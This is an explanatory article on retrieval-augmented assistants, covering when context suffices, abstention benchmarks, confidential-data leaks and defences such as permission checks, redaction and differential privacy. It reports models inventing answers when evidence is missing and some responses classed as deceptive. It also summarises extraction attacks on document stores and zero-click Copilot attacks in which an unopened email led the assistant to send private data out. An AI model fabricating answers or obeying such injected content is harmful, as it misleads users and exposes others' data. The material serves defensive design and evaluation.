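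The context has to settle the answer, so a pay band that includes €58,000 is not enough. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example from the same research. Someone asks which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains what a 404 error means and what causes it is insufficient, even though it is highly relevant.

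The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so software can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, a context that contains a wrong answer can count as sufficient. Maria's superseded 2025 letter would pass if it were the only one retrieved. If the company has two Marias, the context is sufficient only if it also gives enough information to tell them apart. Permission isn't part of the definition, so if Tom can open the minutes of a budget meeting that mention Maria's salary, his context is sufficient.

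Joren and colleagues used a language model to label thousands of cases. People first labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of their labels. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%.

### More text, fewer abstentions

Joren and colleagues tested models from mid-2024, so their figures are out of date. They found that retrieved text made the models more accurate overall but also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

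A model that abstains less because retrieval has given it the answer is working as intended. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers often change over time, and a model with no documents should decline those. The more worrying results come from contexts without the answer. This table shows percentages for the 115 hand-labelled cases.

| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient context | Wrong answers, insufficient context | Abstentions, insufficient context |
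|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 34.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 61.5 |

Only 52 of the contexts were insufficient, so each case changes a model's rate by about two percentage points, and the small rises for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash could be chance. Claude's rise is far too large to be chance. Claude was the most accurate of the five models when the context contained the answer and the second most likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't. A company that tested these models only on questions its files could answer would have picked Claude without seeing how it handled questions they couldn't.

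Insufficient text may even be worse than no text. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions for which retrieval failed, which may be harder, so the added text probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Still, the result suggests that a model could invent salaries more often if a filter removes Maria's letters but leaves the pay bands than if it removes everything about pay.

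On larger benchmarks, leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the text contained one of the facts needed and the model filled in the rest from its training. For example, one question was about an actress's role in the sitcom "Married... with Children", but the retrieved text listed the actresses in a film without their television roles.

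These extra correct answers are a benefit when the facts are public, but for Maria's salary they would be lucky guesses. If Tom asks whether she earns more than €60,000, a random yes or no is correct half the time.

### Whether newer models abstain

Larger and more capable models did not reliably abstain from answering more often in 2025. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Llama models with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained when they should have almost exactly as often as those with 8 billion.

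Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average when the researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. For part of this test, the researchers deleted the text before the final question in a maths or science problem, roughly as an access filter removes text from a personnel file. The models often made up the missing conditions and used them to produce an answer.

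The reasoning text often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models still fail to abstain. Software could try to catch this by scanning the reasoning for doubt, but when Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubt as abstention, more of the abstentions were unwarranted, particularly for s1.1, which its developers had trained to second-guess itself.

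A likely cause is training that rewards a model for reaching an answer a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues saw another family of models abstain less after this training, and Fan and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues that also suggests this. The effect isn't universal, since in Fan and colleagues' test GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning switched on.

Kirichenko and colleagues mostly tested models without retrieval. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave models the documents, which is closer to Tom's situation. They started with questions that leading models could answer from the text, then used language models to damage the text or the question, for example by removing a key fact, adding a contradiction or making a name ambiguous. Light damage left the question answerable, while heavier damage made refusal the correct response.

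Of more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet did best when given a single passage, refusing correctly in 73.0% of the cases that called for it. When given several documents, it refused correctly in 36.1% of such cases, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 47.4%. The multi-document results are more relevant to companies because a company search usually returns several chunks. Questions about business and industry were the hardest of the five subject areas.

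These scores exaggerate the danger of invented answers, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also chose the right reason from six. An assistant that declined Tom's question for the wrong reason would be marked wrong, even though it hadn't invented a salary. On single passages, GPT-4o often gave the wrong reason but failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time.

Models did best when a fact was missing and worst when the text had the wrong level of detail, as when someone asks for a city's average income and the text gives two people's salaries. They often labelled cases of the second kind as missing information, so part of the low score reflects mislabelling rather than guessing. Tom's question is the reverse of the income example, since he wants one person's salary and the text gives a range for her whole grade.

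### Questions about deleted images

OpenAI tested a more extreme case, in which the source is missing, by deleting all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for its successor, GPT-5.

Later models lost much of that improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives about 34% for GPT-5.1-thinking and 54% for GPT-5.2-thinking. When the prompt set strict rules for the form of the answer, such as requiring only an integer, GPT-5.2-thinking answered 88.8% of the time. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing the format over abstaining. The two publications may have used different prompts, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain.

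A payroll form with a salary field that accepts only numbers could cause the same failure. The developer can allow "not available" as a value, which shouldn't stop the model from answering questions whose answers are in the source.

The missing-image test is a poor guide to a model's general honesty. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI classed 1.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's responses as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1-thinking. Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context when health questions might be missing information. But GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the test with an unavailable search tool.

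### When the headings survive the filter

A filter can remove a confidential section but leave its heading in the table of contents. Suppose a company restricts section 6 of a reorganisation plan, and the table of contents still lists it as "Closure of the Lyon office". The heading alone discloses the planned closure. If an employee asks what section 6 contains, the model can also use the heading to make up a believable section, with a closing date and a number of redundancies.

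Which failure has occurred depends on where those details come from. If the model fills them in from what such plans usually contain, they are fabrications. But if the budget in section 4 shows no rent for Lyon after June, a closing date of 30 June is an inference from real text and may well be true. Fabrication is quite plausible, since models readily supplied missing conditions in AbstentionBench's maths problems.

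There is only weak evidence so far for the stronger claim, that a model asked about a missing section will rebuild it from the rest of the document accurately enough to leak its contents. A convincing test would have judges compare the model's version with the real section and with what the same model writes from the heading alone, without knowing which is which. Meanwhile, a company can, with little effort, apply the same access rule to titles, headings and summaries as to the text beneath them.

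### What each remedy costs

Any remedy that makes an assistant decline more often risks making it decline questions it could have answered. Muhamed and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.78) between missing necessary refusals and refusing answerable questions. GPT-4o rarely missed a necessary refusal, but it refused over 60% of answerable questions. Those questions had been lightly damaged, so it should refuse fewer ordinary ones, but an assistant with a refusal rate anywhere near that would be useless to Erik.

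The easiest remedy is for the retriever to return an explicit "nothing found" message. When a payroll query returns no row, the software can send a fixed reply without involving the model, and no answerable question is refused. Vector search needs a similarity cut-off before it can report that nothing was found. In the earlier example with made-up vectors, Maria's letters scored 0.94 and 0.96 and the pay bands 0.80, so a cut-off of 0.9 would leave Tom with no results. The same cut-off would also refuse an employee's question about "carrying over leave" if it scored 0.85 against the right policy.

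OpenAI's tests suggest that models deceive less when they get a clear signal that a source is unavailable. GPT-5.2-thinking's deception rate was 9.1% when every call to a browsing tool returned an error, compared with 54% when images were missing and the output rules were lenient. The tasks differ, so the error message may not explain the whole difference. Error messages also need careful wording, because "you do not have access to this file" reveals that the file exists.

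Instructions also take little effort to add. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) describing situations in which the model should not give a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often with it, and the share of abstentions that were warranted did not fall significantly. But the models in RefusalBench also had explicit permission to refuse, with a list of reasons, and they still made the errors described above. An instruction to answer only from the text is worth including, but the company has to measure its effect on the model it uses.

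A sufficiency gate is a separate check that runs before the model writes anything and stops the process if the context lacks the answer. The automatic rater in *Sufficient Context* gives a rough idea of how often such a gate would be wrong. Its published precision and recall are both 93.5%, which works out to rejecting four of 62 sufficient contexts and passing four of 53 insufficient ones.

Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions a month, 900 of which can be answered from the text they are allowed to see. At those rates, the gate would refuse about 58 of the answerable questions and let through about 8 of the 100 unanswerable ones. If the model then behaved like Gemini 1.5 Pro, it would invent answers to about 3 of those 8, compared with about 40 of the 100 without a gate. It would have answered about 49 of the 58 refused questions correctly. The gate would therefore prevent about 37 invented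 answers a month but also block about 49 correct ones. This calculation assumes the gate and the model fail independently, and in practice the same difficult text may well cause both to fail.

Joren and colleagues considered a plain gate too blunt, because it throws away the correct answers that models give with insufficient context. Their alternative, selective generation, combines the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. To measure confidence, they either asked a model for its two likeliest answers with a probability for each, or sampled 20 answers and had the model judge them repeatedly. A small statistical model, logistic regression, then turns the two signals into a score:

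score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁c + b₂s))

Here c is the confidence, s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise, and the b values come from past questions with known answers. The system answers if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and should raise selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are right).

The method raised accuracy on the questions models chose to answer by up to 2 to 10 percentage points over using confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 points on one dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. If a system answers 700 of 1,000 questions, a 5-point gain means 35 fewer wrong answers, but 300 questions go unanswered, including some it would have got right. For Gemma on the hardest dataset, the sufficiency label gave no improvement over confidence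 alone.

Selective generation suits public facts better than confidential ones. With illustrative values of b₀ = −2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1.5, a model that is 90% confident of Maria's salary after reading the pay bands scores 0.83 when s = 0, so a threshold of 0.8 lets the guess through. High confidence can make up for missing evidence in this formula, which is reasonable when the model might remember the fact from training. For salaries, diagnoses and passwords, a plain gate is better because any answer it rejects had no proper basis.

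Training that rewards abstention could improve the model itself, but the results are mixed. Joren and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 examples and replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know" where the context was insufficient. On one dataset, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%, and correct answers fell from 28.8% to 23.0%. This may be partly due to how they chose the final version. Training was unstable, and they kept the version with the most correct answers, which favours guessing for the same reason accuracy-only benchmarks do.

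Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, has done better. Muhamed and colleagues found that it raised refusal accuracy in OLMo 2 models of every size they tested, by a factor of 3.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The accuracy of ordinary answers improved at every size except that one. In the models that Kirichenko and colleagues followed through training, abstention improved for most kinds of unanswerable question but got worse when the supplied text lacked a key detail, which matters for Tom's question. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few such examples, so a developer building an assistant for personnel files would need to add some.

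A system can also respond to insufficient context by searching again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one component identifies what is missing and starts another search for it. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches for "rashes" and finds the information in files it had passed over.

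The product answered 90.1% of the questions correctly on a benchmark of 824, even when it had to choose among four document collections. This avoids refusing questions whose answers are merely hard to find. But every question in the benchmark has an answer in the documents, so the score doesn't measure what the system does when an access rule has removed the answer. On Tom's question, a persistent search would try other words and other collections, and it might find Maria's salary in budget minutes that nobody remembered to restrict.

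## How retrieval exposes confidential documents, and how access can be restricted

Retrieval reduces fabrication by putting facts in the model's context, but the model can reveal anything in its context. If Tom asks a company's AI model what Maria earns, the model can only guess without retrieval. Once software has fetched Maria's pay letter, only the model's behaviour keeps the real figure from Tom. The company can instruct the model never to reveal salaries, but this only makes disclosure less likely. It is safer to keep the letter out of the context when Tom asks.

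### What researchers drew out of document stores

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, measured both sides of this trade-off on models that are now old. They connected GPT-3.5-turbo to a store of emails by employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They sent 250 queries designed to make the model repeat stored text, without targeting any particular information. The software fetched 452 different emails, and the model produced 208 near-copies of stored text.

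Targeted queries also worked. Another 250 queries extracted 205 pieces of personal information, such as phone numbers, from the emails. The researchers also sent 250 queries to a store of 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients and obtained 148 passages about diseases they had chosen.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how retrieval affects leaks of training data, using GPT-Neo, a small open model whose training text included the Enron emails. Without retrieval, 5,000 queries recovered 245 email addresses from the training data. When the software added unrelated documents to the context, either medical conversations or Wikipedia text, the number fell to 2. An instruction to protect private data did not reduce the leaks, and 252 addresses were recovered. The researchers suggest that a model given documents relies less on what it memorised.

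A third store held a different set of emails, which contained other personal details. With this store, the model disclosed only 4 addresses from its training data, but it also disclosed 20 addresses and 65 phone numbers from the store. Maria's salary was never in the training text, so she doesn't benefit from the drop in training-data leaks, but her salary can now leak from the store because the pay letters are in it.

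Researchers have been slow to publish extraction tests on newer models. In *RAG-CT*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried four attacks, with 100 queries each, on an undefended system running Llama 2. Between 69% and 93% of queries to a medical store, and every query to an email store, extracted at least one item of personal information. The best-known model in their wider tests was GPT-4, which is also out of date. The rates show what an unprotected design allows, but a current model may well refuse more often.

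Lyu and colleagues propose a detector that looks at the search results for signs of an attack. It scores each query as

A = α(1 − H) + βM

where H measures how evenly the similarity scores are spread over the fetched records, M is the lead of the best match over the second, and α and β are weights. A high score means that the query points at a single record. On the medical store, the detector cut the success rate of all four attacks to 8% or less. But a legitimate question can also point at a single record, as Erik's does when he asks what Maria earns. The researchers report how much leaked, not how many honest questions the detector blocked, so a personnel department would have to find that out before using it.

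An attacker can also learn confidential information without extracting any text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes membership inference attacks, in which someone works out from a system's answers whether a particular record is in its database. For example, confirming that Maria has a record in a database of disciplinary cases reveals that she has faced one.

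Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 works published up to April 2026 and found that studies report leakage in units that can't be compared, which makes it hard to say which attacks are worst. They also found that 31 of the 64 papers on attacks covered ones that aim for an effect across many queries, such as recovering as much of a collection as possible, but only 2 of the 56 papers on defences addressed that kind of attack.

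### Where leaks arise

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and identifies five places where information can leak. It gives each proposed defence a maturity score between 0 and 1, which is the average of three shares: the papers that published their code, tested on more than one dataset, and discussed the cost of deployment. For example, of the five papers on differential privacy for stored documents, one published code, three used several datasets and none discussed costs, so the score is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.27.

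| Where it leaks | In the personnel example | Some proposed defences, with maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Stored documents | A pay letter sits in a shared folder | Removing names and other identifiers 0.23; differential privacy 0.27 |
| Vector database | Tom's search can reach the letter's chunks | Access control 0.17; synthetic data 0.67 |
| Retrieved chunks | The letter enters the context for Tom's question | Changes to how the search selects chunks 0.33 |
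| Answer | The reply contains €58,000, or a log keeps it | Output safeguards 0.42; running the model locally 0.13 |
| User's question | Erik types Maria's salary, and a log keeps it | Removing personal details 0.13 |

Few of these scores are high, and the highest in the table, for synthetic data, rests on a single paper. The scores measure how thoroughly researchers have tested each defence in published work on retrieval, so access control's score of only 0.17 doesn't mean it works badly. Companies have relied on file permissions for decades. A more worrying finding is that researchers have paid much less attention to unauthorised people inside an organisation, like Tom, than to removing personal details from documents. Bodea and colleagues also found no experiment that applied several defences in sequence, as a careful company would.

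### Keeping documents out of the index

The index is the searchable copy of the company's documents, with their chunks and vectors. If the company never adds the pay letters to it, no question can retrieve them, however it is worded. Erik can't retrieve them either. This hardly matters for salaries, because he can query the payroll database directly, and the database can check his access rights at the same time. It matters more for documents whose contents aren't also held in a database, such as notes from an appraisal.

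The company has to exclude every copy of the confidential information. If someone pasted the salary into budget minutes, it has to exclude the minutes too. When the company removes a letter that was already in the index, it also has to delete the chunks, the vectors and any stored answers based on them. Mu and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct the original text from vectors, even though vectors look like meaningless numbers.

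Companies often label documents as confidential and set a rule that the assistant must ignore them. This works only if the software obeys the rule everywhere. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, was summarising emails labelled confidential despite rules that should have prevented it. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft's advisory of 3 February blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that a sent message can include the incoming email it replies to. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) confirms that Microsoft acknowledged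 the error and said it had dealt with it.

A fault in Microsoft Copilot let it summarise confidential emails in users' own folders, which bypassed a restriction but did not necessarily show anyone a message they had no right to read. The known facts therefore do not fully support the claim of privacy breaches in an AI-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026). The same fault would be more serious in an assistant that searches a shared store, where a confidentiality label might be the only thing preventing a user from reading a document meant for someone else.

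### Checking permissions before the search

A company that wants Erik to find the letters and Tom not to find them needs a check on who is asking. Call the user u, and let D(u) be the documents in the collection D that u may read. With the check before retrieval, the answer is

a = M(R(q, D(u)), q)

so the model receives only what the user could have opened anyway. With the check after generation, the model answers from the whole of D, and another program then decides whether u may see the answer.

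In the earlier example with made-up vectors, the software fetched Maria's two pay letters ahead of the pay bands and the car park rules. Erik is allowed to read all four documents, so he gets the letters and the correct figure of €58,000 wherever the access check takes place. Tom is allowed to read only the pay bands and the car park rules.

| When the software checks | What the model receives for Tom | What Tom can get |
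|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Pay bands and car park rules | Pay bands, or an invented salary |
| After the search, before the model | Nothing | A "nothing found" message |
| After the model has answered | Both pay letters | €58,000, unless a filter catches it |

The first two options keep Maria's salary from the model. If the software checks permissions before the search, Tom gets the best matches among the documents he may read, but the model can still invent an answer if those documents are related to his question and don't contain it. If the software checks just after the search, it can lose useful results. For example, if Tom asks how the pay bands work and other people's letters take both places in the results, the software discards the letters and he gets nothing, even though he may read the policy. Fetching more documents before the check reduces this problem.

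The third option, checking finished answers, is much weaker because the model already has the secret. A filter that looks for "€58,000" may miss "a little under sixty thousand", and the letters may already be in the system's logs. The check is useful as a second barrier but shouldn't be the first.

Commercial search services can check permissions when someone asks a question. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a service that stores a list of permitted users and groups with each document and checks the searcher's identity against that list. The service copies the list automatically for some kinds of file, but the developer has to supply it for others.

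In the simplest form of access restriction that Microsoft documents, the company's application passes the user's identity to the search as text, and the search excludes documents that don't match it. Comparing text doesn't verify who the user is, so the application must do that reliably. An application that runs everyone's searches under one powerful account would defeat the check.

Microsoft supports up to 1,000 permission entries for each file in SharePoint, its document-sharing system, and warns that the search may not enforce any beyond that. A company can stay within the limit by granting access to groups rather than to individuals, since a group counts as one entry however many people belong to it.

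### Stale permissions and over-shared folders

A search that relies on copied permissions may apply outdated ones. Microsoft applies SharePoint permissions after synchronising them into its index. Amazon's equivalent service identifies a user's groups from data it collected earlier, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*.

Suppose Erik moves to another department on a Monday, and payroll removes his access to Maria's file the same day. If the index updates its permissions every Sunday night, Erik can no longer open the letter in SharePoint, but the assistant can keep quoting it to him for almost a week. The delay also affects Maria's new manager, who has a right to the letter from Monday but can't get it through the assistant until the update.

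The company can run updates more often, which uses more computing. It can also have the software check in SharePoint whether the user may read each fetched chunk before passing it to the model. With five chunks, this adds up to five permission checks per question, which seems like little extra work to protect salaries and diagnoses. Stored answers need a check too, or the assistant could give Tom a reply it wrote for Erik.

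Up-to-date permissions don't help if they are too broad. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but John reports that many can view far more than anyone intended, through public links, company-wide sites and groups that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft describes such oversharing as one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. In the TikTok sketch mentioned in the title of John's article, Copilot reads a restructuring plan while helping an employee with her quarterly goals, and she learns of her own dismissal.

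The sketch is fiction, but Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John of "many cases" in which AI agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells software to monitor such agents, so it has an interest in the problem, and Bargury gave no figures. The explanation is still convincing. Finding a misplaced salary file by hand could take hours, which protected it in practice even when the permissions did not. An assistant does the same search in seconds, even if Tom doesn't know the file exists.

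Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey by the software vendor CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it would expose confidential data. Before launching an assistant, a company can check for exposed documents by searching for "salary", "diagnosis" and "redundancy" from an ordinary employee's account. Any confidential documents that turn up were already exposed, so restricting access to them improves security with or without the assistant.

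Permission checks also can't stop an outsider who gets the assistant to misuse a permitted user's access. Fortune (2025) reported in June that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have exposed emails, spreadsheets and chats. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. A year later, the security company Varonis found another flaw, SearchLeak, which let attackers steal emails and authentication codes, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

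Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more zero-click attacks in December 2026, under the name ReLeak. Researchers at Cato AI Labs, not hackers, developed them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report. An email that the victim never opened could lead Copilot to send private work data to an outside server. Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world attacks. Permission checks don't stop such attacks because the victims are allowed to read the data that Copilot retrieves, so the defence has to control where the data can go next.

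### Permitted documents that add up to a secret

Tom may be entitled to read every document the assistant uses and still learn something he shouldn't. Suppose last year's budget gives the total pay of Maria's team as €171,000 for three people. This year's gives €229,000 for four, and the staff directory lists Maria as the only newcomer. If nobody else's pay changed,

€229,000 − €171,000 = €58,000

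and Tom has her exact salary. The permission check passes both budgets and the directory because he may read them all. The assistant hasn't invented anything either, since the figure follows from its sources.

People could always do this calculation, but an assistant that keeps searching until it has enough information makes it much easier, because nobody has to notice that the two budgets can be combined. The company could hide pay totals for small teams, but that wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a department's pay totals with 40 and 41 people also differ by one salary.

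A system can also track what it reveals over a series of questions. Xu and colleagues mention SEAL-Tag, which collects evidence across queries to limit this kind of disclosure and is one of two defences they found that address attacks spread over many queries. Such tracking has to connect Tom's question in March about last year's budget with his question in June about this year's. It also misses the case where Tom and a colleague ask one question each.

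### Changing the text itself

If Tom needs part of a confidential document, the company can alter the text before the model receives it. The most familiar method is redaction, which removes names, numbers and other identifying details. Redaction works best on information with a regular form, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and less well when the surrounding text identifies someone. For example, a letter to "Employee A, our only tax specialist in Lyon" still identifies its recipient to anyone who works there.

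*Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who mentions returning from a hospital's oncology department and says that chemotherapy is going well. This reveals a cancer treatment without naming the patient. The paper also cites Shi and colleagues, who found that removing every named item leaves almost nothing useful. Redaction causes the same problem for Erik, because a pay letter without its salary can't answer his question and may lead the model to guess.

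Replacing details with aliases preserves more of the meaning. In *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2026) use a small local model to swap names, dates and numbers for believable substitutes before sending the text to GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet. The substitutes have to fit together, so if Saudi Arabia becomes Qatar, Riyadh becomes Doha. Software then uses a table to restore the originals in the answer.

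The best combination answered correctly and hid the sensitive information on 83.67% of 600 questions. The three local models scored between 75% and 78% on a stricter test of whether they hid every sensitive item, so a good deal of sensitive information still reached the outside company.

This method protects Maria's salary from the company that runs the model, but not from Tom, because restoring the originals puts the real figure back in the answer. The answer therefore still needs a permission check. The method could also produce a false salary when the model does arithmetic on a replaced figure. Suppose the local model replaces €58,000 with €61,000, and Erik asks what Maria would earn after a 4% rise. The outside model correctly calculates €63,440 from the replacement, but that number isn't in the table, so the software doesn't change it. Erik sees €63,440 when the right answer is €60,320.

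Synthetic data goes further by replacing whole documents with artificial ones. Zeng and colleagues had a language model extract the key points of each document and write a new document from them. A second model then looked for private information, and a third rewrote the text until the second found none. In a test with GPT-3.5 and a document store that mixed Wikipedia text with personal details from the Enron emails, targeted queries extracted 167 pieces of personal information from the original documents, 28 from simple paraphrases and none from the synthetic versions.

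Answer quality held up fairly well. The researchers scored answers to four sets of general-knowledge questions by how much wording they shared with the correct answers (a measure called ROUGE-L). The synthetic store preserved all of the improvement from retrieval on two sets, and about 78% and 68% of it on the others. But the questions were about Wikipedia facts, and answering them didn't require any of the private details that had been removed.

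Maria's salary is both the private detail and the answer the assistant has to give Erik. A synthetic pay letter showing €56,000 would hide the real figure from Tom, but it would also give Erik a false one, with a citation. Synthetic data suits an assistant that learns from past cases, such as one that helps nurses with common symptoms, but not one that has to report what a particular person's record says.

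A less demanding option is to have a model summarise each retrieved document with the question in mind and pass on only the summary. In the 2024 extraction tests, Zeng and colleagues found that this roughly halved leakage from untargeted queries. It did little against targeted ones, and the amount of personal information extracted from the emails rose. This makes sense because a summary keeps what is relevant to the question, so a summary written for a question about Maria's pay would include her salary. In Lyu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4, between 40% and 87% of malicious queries to the medical store still obtained personal information after summarising, depending on the attack.

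A similarity cut-off has the same weakness, because Maria's letters are the closest matches to a question about her pay.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits mathematically how much any one person's data can affect what a system says. Take two collections, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's records. A randomised system A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

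Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no output can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with Maria's real records as without them, so Tom learns very little about her from the answer.

The same limit applies to Erik's answers if the guarantee covers the whole assistant. Suppose that D contains Maria's pay letter and D′ has a blank page in its place. With the blank page, the assistant guesses from her pay band and says "€58,000" one time in eleven. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, the chance that it says "€58,000" with the real letter in the collection is at most

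2.72 × 1/11 ≈ 0.25

So Erik would get a wrong answer, or none, at least three times in four. For the assistant to be right 99% of the time, ε would have to be at least 4.5. That is very weak protection for a salary, because it allows some outputs to be about 90 times as likely with one version of the collection as with the other.

Differential privacy works much better for questions about large groups. A standard technique adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to a total before releasing it. If all salaries lie between €30,000 and €90,000, changing one person's salary can change a total by at most €60,000. With ε = 1, the noise has an average size of €60,000. For 500 employees with a total pay of €29 million, that is an error of about 0.2%, which most managers would accept. For Maria's team of four, with a total of €229,000, it is about 26%. The noise would stop Tom from working out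 her salary by subtraction, but it would also make the team's budget figure too inaccurate to use.

Repeated questions weaken the guarantee because the values of ε add up. Ten answers at ε = 1 can amount to ε = 10, where the permitted ratio is about 22,000, so the system must eventually stop answering or add more noise. Xu and colleagues describe DP-SynRAG, which avoids this by using its whole privacy allowance once to create a synthetic collection that people can then query freely. Other methods apply differential privacy to individual words, to the search or to the writing of the answer. Xu and colleagues warn that such confidentiality controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality. A company could sensibly use differential privacy for pay statistics that all staff may see, and answer questions about one person's salary from payroll after a permission check.

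## Checking each claim against its source

Erik has the right to see Maria's pay letters, and the assistant has fetched the correct ones. Its answer can still contain errors, because a model can misread a letter or add a detail that no document contains. A support check looks for such errors after the model has written an answer and before Erik sees it. It has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
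2. Find evidence for each claim.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Release the claim, repair it or withhold it.

Suppose the assistant writes: "Maria earns €58,000. She got a 4.5% rise this year, which took her past the middle of her pay band." The 2026 letter supports the salary. Checking the rise requires both letters, because it compares her new salary with the previous €55,500 (58,000/55,500 is about 1.045). The pay policy contradicts the claim about the band, which runs from €55,000 to €65,000, so its middle is €60,000. The software can release the salary and the rise, and delete or correct the claim about the band.

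### Splitting an answer into claims

Each claim has to make sense by itself. "She got a 4.5% rise" could match another employee's letter, so the software has to rewrite it as "Maria Lindqvist got a 4.5% rise in 2026".

Language models are good at extracting the claims from an answer. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 were accurate but unclear without their context. Fan and colleagues compared HalluHard's extraction program with two people who extracted claims from the same ten answers. The program extracted 128 claims, including seven valid ones that at least one person had overlooked. It missed none that the people had found, and only one of its claims should not have been extracted.

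This step can still miss errors. HalluHard's program extracts only claims that come with a citation, so a fabricated claim without one never reaches the judge. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) instead marks every uncited claim as unsupported, which is safer for a workplace assistant. Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the connection between facts. "Maria got a rise because she threatened to leave" might become two claims, both true, without any check on whether the threat led to the rise.

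### A judge that reads full documents

HalluHard's judge, which produced the hallucination rates given earlier, is software that finds evidence and reaches a verdict on each claim. A language model writes a search query for the claim, and the search returns five possible sources. The judge can open up to two web pages and one PDF in full. If it needs more evidence, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times in all. An embedding model then picks the passages closest to the claim, about 1,500 words at most, and GPT-5-mini compares those passages with the claim. If GPT-5-mini can't decide, a model that can browse the web takes over.

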